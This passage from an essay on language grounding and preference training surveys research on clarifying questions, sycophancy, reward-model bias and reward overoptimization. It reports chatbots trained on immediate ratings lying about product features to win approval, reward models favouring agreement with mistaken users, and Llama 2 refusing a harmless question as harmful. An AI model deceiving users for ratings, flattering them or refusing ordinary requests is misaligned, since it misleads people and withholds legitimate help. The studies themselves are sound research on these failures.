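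The instructions to raters matter too. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which preference training emphasized factual accuracy. InstructGPT's labelers had to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, so truthfulness counted but helpfulness could outweigh it.

### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection but denies that it selects for the right thing. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its states are tested against the world, and the frog itself suffers when they are wrong. A language model's answer only has to satisfy a rater, who compares the text with beliefs formed by living in the world. The model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model "borrows its world-connection from the raters". *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025)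 likewise calls any grounding available to these models "human-delivered", and argues that they get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it.

People also borrow connections from each other, as the comparison with uranium shows, but they don't borrow all of them. Someone who has never seen uranium has seen metal, felt heavy things and been ill, and can build an idea of uranium from these. That person already has Harnad's 1,000 words, while the model borrows every connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their post that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case.

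Cojocariu thinks no amount of borrowing from people can make up for a model's lack of direct experience. A child knows cats from touching and chasing them before learning the word, which then attaches to that experience, and text can't pass the experience on. To illustrate this, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers' use of "outside", "heavy" and "storm" changes with their surroundings, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for some fresh air. Cojocariu argues that the model's associations would start to shift only when the settlers' own writing entered a future training corpus.

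Feedback offers a faster way. The settlers would give the advice about fresh air a very low rating, and training on such ratings would change the advice even if the settlers never wrote about Mars. The ratings contain information about the settlers' situation that the model's training text lacks. That information still passes through the settlers, so Cojocariu could call this borrowing as well. But the model's behavior would now depend on conditions on Mars, which the example was supposed to show was impossible.

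Some newer systems depend less on human judges. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's models, which are trained on images, language and a robot's movements. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully, which is closer to the frog's situation. This probably wouldn't satisfy Cojocariu, who requires a history of encounters that matter to the organism, not just more kinds of data.

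### Whether text is already enough

Other philosophers think feedback is unnecessary because the training text already supplies the connection. They are externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the strings of text a model receives have "natural histories", which may be enough for its words to refer even if it receives nothing else.

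Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree with this view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, but illustrate it with an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her math teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she has never met him and has no other beliefs about him. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from people who used it for him, and a language model also picks up names from people.

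Lederman and Mahowald make a similar argument in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), that a word in a model's output can refer derivatively, through a causal chain that leads back to the training text and from there to, say, Shakespeare. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way, may be all that grounding requires, though it doesn't defend this in detail.

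If the externalists are right, a base model's words refer before anyone has rated an answer. Feedback could still matter for the model's internal states, and so for Coelho Mollo and Millière's question, because a system can produce words that refer to something without having internal states about it. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare contains words that refer to him, but nothing inside the photocopier is about him. A causal chain could likewise make a model's words refer to Shakespeare, and leave open whether the model has any states about him that help determine what it writes next.

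### Whether meaning requires intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a causal chain to the world isn't enough to give even words their meaning. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would call her statement false, although it would be true if "bat" meant a baseball bat, so what she meant must help determine what she said. Using a name learned from others also requires an intention to refer to what they refer to. The philosopher Saul Kripke observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's outputs have no meaning of their own because the model has no such intentions, and that readers supply the meaning.

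Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They reply that any intention required must be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a community of speakers, and they see no clear argument that a model can't have it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think human feedback connects a model's words to the world, because they describe a fine-tuned model as still only predicting tokens, with people sometimes deciding which continuation is correct. This description fits supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, which reinforces the model's own answers according to their scores. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only at the network's input. Later layers combine each token's vector with information from the words before it, so "bat" gets different vectors after "cricket" and after "vampire".

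Their definition of an intention may support the opposing view, because it doesn't require a conscious plan. An implicit intention, as they define it, is a connection from an internal representation to behavior, as when Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat". If a model has an internal state about the animal, and this state causes it to write "bat", the model seems to have something close to an implicit intention. To rule this out, we would first have to decide whether the model's internal states are about anything, which is the question Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to answer.

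Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that training on text can't be sensitive to meaning. A community could have a language that looks exactly like English but has wildly different meanings. If its members produced the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English. Ratings might make a difference, because raters from this community could judge different answers to be true, but only if the two languages differed over which sentences are true. A rater judges a whole answer, and the score can't distinguish between two interpretations that make all the same answers true. Feedback can therefore rule out many interpretations of a model's words, but not all.

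### Labels from models

Models now supply many of the labels in preference data. On the selection-history theory, grounding through feedback depends on whether the facts influence which answer wins, so in principle the judge doesn't have to be human. Suppose a user asks for the best route home, and one answer uses a certain bridge while another avoids it. The table shows when the bridge's closure would change which answer is preferred.

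| How the developer gets the label | When the label would change |
|---|---|
| A person checks the traffic news | At the next check |
| A person relies on memory | After hearing about the closure |
| A model judges without access to the news | After someone retrains it on text that mentions the closure |
| The larger model's answer always wins | Never |

Using a model to judge answers adds a link to the chain between the bridge and the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory allows long chains, so a state could still acquire the function of carrying information about the world. But the problem of approval also arises here, because training will favor a state that tracks the judge's systematic mistakes. If the judge learned from human ratings, those mistakes may include the raters' as well as its own.

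The last row describes many of the preference pairs behind Olmo 3. The larger model is right more often, so the training probably makes Olmo more accurate. But when the larger model is wrong and the smaller one is right, the wrong answer is still marked as preferred. The standard is what another model wrote, which is closer to the standard in pretraining than to that of a rater who checks facts.

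In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on what the model's code does rather than on whether a person finds it convincing. For code and mathematics, this is a firmer basis for accuracy than human approval. Human raters therefore help connect words like "bridge" or "uranium" to the world mainly because they can check many things that programs can't.

### "Uranium" and "harmful"

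Human verdicts may have a larger role for moral words than for words like "uranium". The published arguments are mostly about things like flies, bats and uranium, so what follows extends them to a case they don't cover. An atom is uranium if it has 92 protons, and if every rater believed that a lump of thorium was uranium, they would all be mistaken.

Whether something is harmful depends only partly on facts that are independent of people's judgments. Chemistry determines whether two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, but whether a cruel joke at a comedy roast is harmful depends on which effects count as harm and how much they count. On some views in moral philosophy, the correct answer depends partly on what people judge, or would judge after careful thought. A rater's verdict on the joke would then help set the standard for harm, as English speakers' habits help determine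 what counts as correct English, rather than only being evidence about an independent fact. If so, feedback could connect a model more directly to harm than to uranium, since the verdicts themselves enter the training.

Moral realists would reject this, because they think moral facts don't depend on anyone's verdict. Slavery was terribly harmful even when many people approved of it. Views that do tie harm to human judgment tend to require informed and careful judgment, and a contractor's comparison of two answers under a company's instructions is a poor substitute for that. Models trained before and after OpenAI changed its policy on refusals would apply "harmful" to different things because the company's rules had changed. At best, then, this kind of feedback connects the word "harmful" to the judgments of particular people working under particular instructions.

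Even that connection can fail, as when Llama 2 called a question about where to buy a can of coke harmful and illegal. If some internal state has the function of detecting harmful requests, it misfired here, as the frog's cells do when they respond to a pellet. But perhaps the harmful requests in training mostly contained suspicious words, and training selected the state because it detected those words. In that case the state worked correctly, but its function had little to do with harm. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models' internal states have partly alien contents, which don't match human concepts. So a developer who finds a state that becomes active whenever users ask for something harmful can't assume that it represents harm. They would have to test it on harmless requests that contain suspicious words, like the one about coke.

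## Whether feedback teaches shared understanding and practical success

Even if a chatbot's words refer to the right things, it can still misunderstand what the user wants or give advice that doesn't work when the user follows it. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argue in *Experience Grounds Language* that people learn language by using it with others and seeing what it does. One of their examples is a toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" and learns the force of the word from people's reactions, which a learner that only reads never gets.

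Language models have learned far more from text than Bisk and colleagues expected when they thought that training on more text was reaching diminishing returns. Their point about reactions still stands, because it concerns what information the learner receives, regardless of how well the learner uses it.

Preference data supplies some information about shared understanding and practical success. When a labeler compares two answers, the model gets a reaction to its own words, which pretraining never provides. But the labeler often isn't the person who asked, and judges the answer before anyone has replied to it or acted on it. Bisk and colleagues observed that evaluating text this way separates it from its effects on people, and that those effects would teach a model a lot but are hard to annotate.

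### Three ways of establishing understanding

In the theory of conversational grounding, as *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarizes it, what someone says becomes common ground only after the speakers have enough evidence that they understood and accepted it. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied three ways of providing this evidence:

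- A clarification checks what the other person meant. A student says that being leader of the class is like being president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- An acknowledgment, such as "I see", signals understanding.
- A follow-up asks for more information about something already understood. Someone says that friends at work are upset about their leaving for a new job, and the listener asks whether they are happy about the job.

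The researchers sampled 100 emotional support chats, 100 English lessons and 100 attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 read the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labeled the acts in the human and model messages, and the table shows how often each occurred.

| Conversations | Follow-ups, people / GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgments, people / GPT-3.5 | Clarifications, people / GPT-3.5 |
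|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts, which matches the mean of their reductions for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgments (83.4%) and clarifications (84.8%). But the rates in the table imply an average reduction of only about 48% for follow-ups, because GPT-3.5 asked nearly as many as the human teachers did. The result for acknowledgments also depends on the definition, which covers only messages that do nothing else. A message that said "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and then gave advice did not count.

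GPT-3.5 also used these acts at different points from people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its agreement with the human speakers averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and for acknowledgments, and almost 0 for clarifications. For comparison, the researchers had pairs of therapists and counselors write the next message in some of the emotional support chats. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.29 to 0.48, although the highest figure, for clarifications, is based on only four cases.

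### What preference training changed

To find the cause, the researchers trained a Mistral model with SFT and then DPO, and tested it on the emotional support chats. They also tested Llama models that another group had trained on human feedback.

| Writer | Follow-ups | Acknowledgments | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
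| Mistral, SFT then DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama, base model | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama, SFT then PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference optimization "erodes" conversational grounding. The table supports this for follow-ups in all three comparisons, but mostly not for acknowledgments and clarifications. DPO raised Mistral's acknowledgments well above the human rate and may have raised its clarifications, so the share of messages with at least one of the three acts rose from 32.6% to 36.0%.

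The conclusion rests mainly on agreement with people about when to use each act. For Mistral, agreement fell from 0.18 to 0.15 for follow-ups, from 0.27 to 0.19 for acknowledgments and from 0.12 to 0.10 for clarifications. Each drop is within the margin of error, and DPO started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement, which was probably high partly by luck. But agreement also tended to fall over the course of DPO, and it fell for all three acts in the Llama models with both DPO and PPO. So preference training probably made the models worse at timing these acts, and it made them ask fewer follow-ups.

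The preference data is a plausible cause. In UltraFeedback, which the researchers used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. GPT-4 judged those answers, but human judgments had a similar effect on the Llama models.

Instructing a model to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. With a prompt describing all three acts, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups in 42.3% of its messages, 1.5 times as often as the human supporters. Its agreement with them rose only to 0.26 on follow-ups and stayed around chance on clarifications.

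### Misunderstandings in real conversations

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models, taken from WildChat, and with Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

| Share of turns | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
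|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper's main finding is that people clarify three times as often as language models and ask about 16 times as many follow-up questions, but this compares users with assistants, and someone seeking information naturally asks more questions than someone providing it. The human assistants clarified no more often than the chatbots. But users had to correct the chatbots six times as often as the human assistants, which suggests that the chatbots needed to clarify more. This comparison is rough because the tasks in the collections differ.

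Problems also tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, 12% of first turns showed a problem, such as a correction, but the rate rose to 30% after a turn that already had one. The first misunderstanding may have caused the next, or some requests may be difficult throughout. Users began 10.7% of sessions by retrying a request from the previous half hour.

The researchers turned some of these requests into a test called RIFTS, in which a model must choose whether to ask for clarification, offer a follow-up or simply answer. Seven models chose correctly 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They did almost perfectly on requests that only needed an answer, but correctly asked for clarification or offered a follow-up on only about 2% of the rest. However, the response counted as correct depends on another model's prediction of what users would do next, and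 those predictions were only moderately better than chance. For example, models are supposed to ask for clarification when a user asks "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would be happy with a list of common causes.

### Why rating one turn penalizes a question

Suppose ten people ask a chatbot "Who played Annie?" Five mean the 2014 film, three the 1982 one and two the 1999 one. One reply names the actress from 2014, and another asks which version the user means. A labeler who sees only these two replies has to compare an answer with a question that hasn't led to one yet. But if the conversation continued, the first reply would satisfy five people and the second could satisfy all ten.

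Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models so often guess instead of asking. They propose judging the model's first reply only after the conversation has continued. Simulated users, each with a particular answer in mind, respond to the clarifying question, and the model then gives its final answer. The preferred first reply is the one that leads to the right answer for the most users. A tie goes to the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

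With three base models, this method improved the score for matching users' intended answers by 4 to 5% over ordinary preference labels. The models also got somewhat better at deciding whether to ask. These are modest gains on short factual questions, with simulated users who always know what they mean and never get annoyed. Real users may give up instead of replying, and the tie rule penalizes an extra turn only when both replies work equally well.

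Newer methods reward the question itself. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use GRPO over several turns with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply increases the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. A reply to a specific question that raises this probability from 20% to 80% earns ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, while a reply to a vague "Could you tell me more?" might earn nothing. The other reward depends on whether the original request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The researchers found that with prompting alone, models either questioned every request or asked questions too vague to help.

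*When and What to Ask* (2026) takes a similar approach. It hides part of a question from the model, and a simulated user reveals only what the model asks for. Both methods need a known correct answer. They could teach a model to ask which Annie someone means, but they wouldn't on their own teach it what to ask someone deciding whether to leave elderly parents for a job.

### How often newer models ask

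Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 generations 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognized 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous, but when asked to answer them, the models requested clarification at most about 5% of the time. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was a tendency to say yes. Su and Cardie attribute the failure to ask for clarification to rewards that favor useful-looking answers.

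More recent models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of them on office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, when an agent may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

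Asking more often isn't always better. *LHAW* (2026), which introduced the underspecified tasks, reports that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while the Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Some chatbots now ask questions, then, but choosing the right moment is still difficult. These tests compare finished products, so they don't show whether preference training caused the differences.

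### Feeling understood

A clarifying question can also make a user less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or getting a smart lock installed. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement. For instance, after asking who should install the lock, the assistant could give a recommendation that respected the user's choice but missed the one-week deadline.

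People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept errors in parts of the decision that the questions had covered. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change.

Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of errors in advance, so the experiment leaves out the main benefit of clarification, that it can prevent errors. The answers given after questions were also more personal, which may have caused some of the effect. Still, the result is a problem for training on satisfaction, because a developer who rewarded high ratings at the end of a conversation could end up with a model whose questions make people feel understood without improving the advice.

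### Rating advice before and after the outcome

In ordinary preference training, a labeler judging advice has to predict whether it will work, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge sees the outcome before judging the advice.

In their main setting, a customer chooses among three products. The chatbot can see all the features, while the customer has to ask about them. Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none has it. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer leaves without a purchase. A dishonest one says that a television has 8K, and the customer buys it and gives the conversation a high rating. The researchers measured how well customers really did with a utility score:

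- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable product costs $1,000 therefore scores 0.8.

A large Llama model played both the customer and the judge, and produced 10,000 comparisons for training. It compared conversations as soon as they ended to train one set of models (immediate feedback), and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement to train the other (hindsight feedback). A small Llama model trained with PPO on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. With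 DPO and immediate feedback, the utility was −0.51, somewhat better than with PPO.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with two DPO-trained models.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

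A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the two models. Training on immediate feedback also did harm outside shopping. On HaluEval, a test of recognizing made-up information, the model's question-answering accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after this training. After training with hindsight, it was 58%.

Training used simulated outcomes. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, but the chatbot's claims must not be able to influence it. If the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K, the customer may believe it, but the simulated television still won't have 8K. Even when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, utility after PPO was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 reached with a much larger simulator.

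The experiment rewards lying unusually strongly, because the customer can't check anything before buying and the outcome is a simple fact about a product. Labelers with time to look things up would catch some of these lies. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events may need more elaborate simulations. Nobody can reliably simulate how a person will feel two years after moving away from their parents, and any attempt would build in assumptions about what makes a good life.

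### Rewards measured in the world

In 2025, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for training agents on real outcomes. They contrast rewards from the environment with human prejudgment, in which a person rates an action before its consequences are known. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal essay about their proposal, gives the example of a health agent that observes whether a user's sleep improved. Such an agent could discover that an unfamiliar routine works, even though a labeler might have rejected it for sounding odd. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from their own experience over long periods, instead of from short exchanges with people.

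Rewarding a model for measured outcomes means labelers don't have to guess an answer's consequences, but someone still has to decide which consequences matter. A sleep tracker can show that a user slept an hour longer after giving up evenings with friends, but not whether the change was good for them overall. A developer could also measure loneliness, but would then have to decide how much extra sleep makup for a given increase in it. Labelers make such trade-offs, even if badly, whenever they pick one answer over another.

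*"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* raises a more basic objection. It agrees that powerful agents may learn mainly from experience, but argues that Silver and Sutton don't know how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. An agent rewarded based on the tracker's reading might learn to care about the reading itself. The essay is more optimistic about current reasoning models, and tentatively suggests that if they can learn that "winding up with the right math answer is good", they can learn in the same way that flagrant lying is bad. This seems reasonable for lies that somebody detects, but in the shopping experiment the lie about resolution earned a high rating until the judge saw the outcome.

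*Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts that evidence of what happened is needed, but argues that people also learn from each other through language. A friend's explanation of why a remark was hurtful can teach someone more than a measurement of how upset the listener was. Preference data discards most such explanations, so the criticism also applies to ordinary feedback.

### Three alternatives to a labeler's comparison

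Developers can already collect several signals that an outside labeler doesn't provide.

| Signal | What it connects a model to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions | What the person who asked actually meant | Errors the user doesn't notice |
| Tests that check an answer | Whether the answer meets a fixed standard | Whether the user needed what the test measures |
| Results of an agent's actions | What happens after the action | Effects nobody measures, and whether the result was worth having |

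A user who writes "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" reveals something about the request that a labeler could only have guessed. Shaikh and colleagues suggest using their predictor of such reactions as a reward model. But many dissatisfied users leave without commenting, and satisfied ones may be mistaken, like the customers who gave the dishonest shopping assistant good ratings. Users also reward flattery, which contributed to OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025. Corrections can be wrong too. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested five models in four-turn conversations and found that some almost never accepted a correction, while others gave in to misleading ones. Training a model to avoid complaints could make it more willing to accept corrections, including misleading ones. Later reactions are more informative, so a developer would learn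 more from a customer returning a television than from a rating at checkout.

Tests, where they exist, are the most reliable of the three signals. They can cover part of a conversation; for example, a simulated user can check whether the model asked for a missing detail. But a program can pass every test and still do something the user didn't want, if the request was ambiguous and the tests check only one reading of it. Tests also give little information about contested values, and Olmo 3's ranking of values changed least in the training stage that used tests.

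The results of actions come closest to what Bisk and colleagues had in mind, since the model's words have effects and the model gets feedback on them. Learning from results works well when an agent can try many times and its failures do little harm, such as when it repairs software in a sandbox. With medical or financial advice, people would suffer the failures from which the model learns, which is one reason Liang and colleagues simulated the results. Some results are also impossible to interpret on their own. If a user takes a job in another city and is happy a year later, the developer still doesn't know whether the user would have been happier at home.

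## What happens when raters approve of wrong or flattering answers

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that people lose most of their body heat through their heads, and asks whether a good hat can replace a coat. Answer A agrees and adds a precise percentage. Answer B calls this a myth, explains that a bare head loses roughly as much heat as any other bare skin of the same area, and recommends the coat. A labeler who half-believes the myth and has no time to check may choose A because it sounds confident and agrees with the user.

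Suppose 55 of 100 raters choose A, a wrong answer that agrees with the user. The reward gap in favor of A is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In the ideal solution with β = 0.1, a model that agreed with the user 20% of the time before preference optimization would agree 65% of the time afterward. If only 45 raters had chosen A, it would agree 3% of the time. When raters are almost evenly divided, a few mistaken votes can change which answer most users get.

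The reward model also scores answers on subjects that no labeler judged. Checking a claim about tax law takes knowledge, but confidence and agreement with the user are easy to detect in any text. The reward model may therefore score confident, agreeable answers higher on these subjects too, which leads the language model to produce more of them.

### Errors that a confident tone hides

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and another group rate the same texts for overall quality. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training on such ratings gives a model only a weak incentive to avoid factual errors.

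The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
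| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers checked only 300 texts across five sets of instructions, or about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% may be only two or three texts. The growing gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' error rates is more convincing. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

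Crowdworkers seem to have judged errors partly from a general impression. They marked a text as less factual when it answered a different question from the one asked, although its claims were no less true. Texts that sounded more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be partly because good answers tend to sound assertive.

### Agreement with the user

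Raters can also prefer a reply because it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same. No single feature changed the probability that raters would choose a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful replies. GPT-4 judged which replies were truthful, so the analysis misses errors that GPT-4 did not recognize.

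*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the same question in three datasets (HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models) and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure toward flattery therefore seems to come more from particular topics and ways of collecting data than from preference data in general.

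Sharma and colleagues also tested replies to users who were definitely wrong, using 266 misconceptions. For each one, they paired a reply that explained the mistake with a persuasive reply that endorsed it, selected from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible.

The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgments, behaved similarly. It usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the most plausible misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the false reply higher 95% of the time. The 95% figure overstates the preference for flattery, because a correction without an explanation is also less informative.

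### Biases in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether current reward models still have these problems, using four strong open models and an older one, DeBERTa. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the model favored the user's answer.

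| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Unlike DeBERTa, the newer models clearly distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, but even the best of them favors a mistaken user's suggestion about a quarter of the time on questions it otherwise gets right.

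All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." When the *correct* answer included the hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores would discourage a model from expressing uncertainty, even when uncertainty is warranted.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can create a new problem. DeBERTa favored long answers, as early reward models typically did. Developers trained several of the newer models to avoid this, and those models now sometimes prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two other methods of correcting for length that made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer.

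Fein and colleagues tried to repair the finished reward models without retraining them. For example, they found the direction in a model's activations that separates hedged from unhedged answers, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the hedging and length biases, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a percentage point of its original 70.1%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so making a reward model ignore agreement can't fix sycophancy.

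These tests mostly used questions with known answers, and Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots on the scores. How much of the bias a chatbot learns depends on how the scores are used to optimize it.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model that is fairly accurate on ordinary answers can still fail when a language model is trained to maximize its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge answers throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

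The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence of the trained model from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Near the start, the first term dominates and quality improves. As d grows, the logarithm eventually outweighs a. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

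The table uses made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4. It sets the proxy score equal to d because the measured proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL.

| KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

A developer who saw only the middle column would keep training long after the answers had started to get worse. The KL penalty and early stopping help by limiting d, but the developer still needs an independent measure of quality to find the peak. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak's height for proxies of different sizes. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

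Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

In both cases, a model stood in for human judgment. Real raters are less consistent than a gold reward model, and a persuasive answer can mislead them, so the measure of "true quality" in these experiments is more reliable than any a developer can get from people.

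### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. Agreement becomes more common exactly when answers that agree with the false belief have a higher average weight than answers that correct it.

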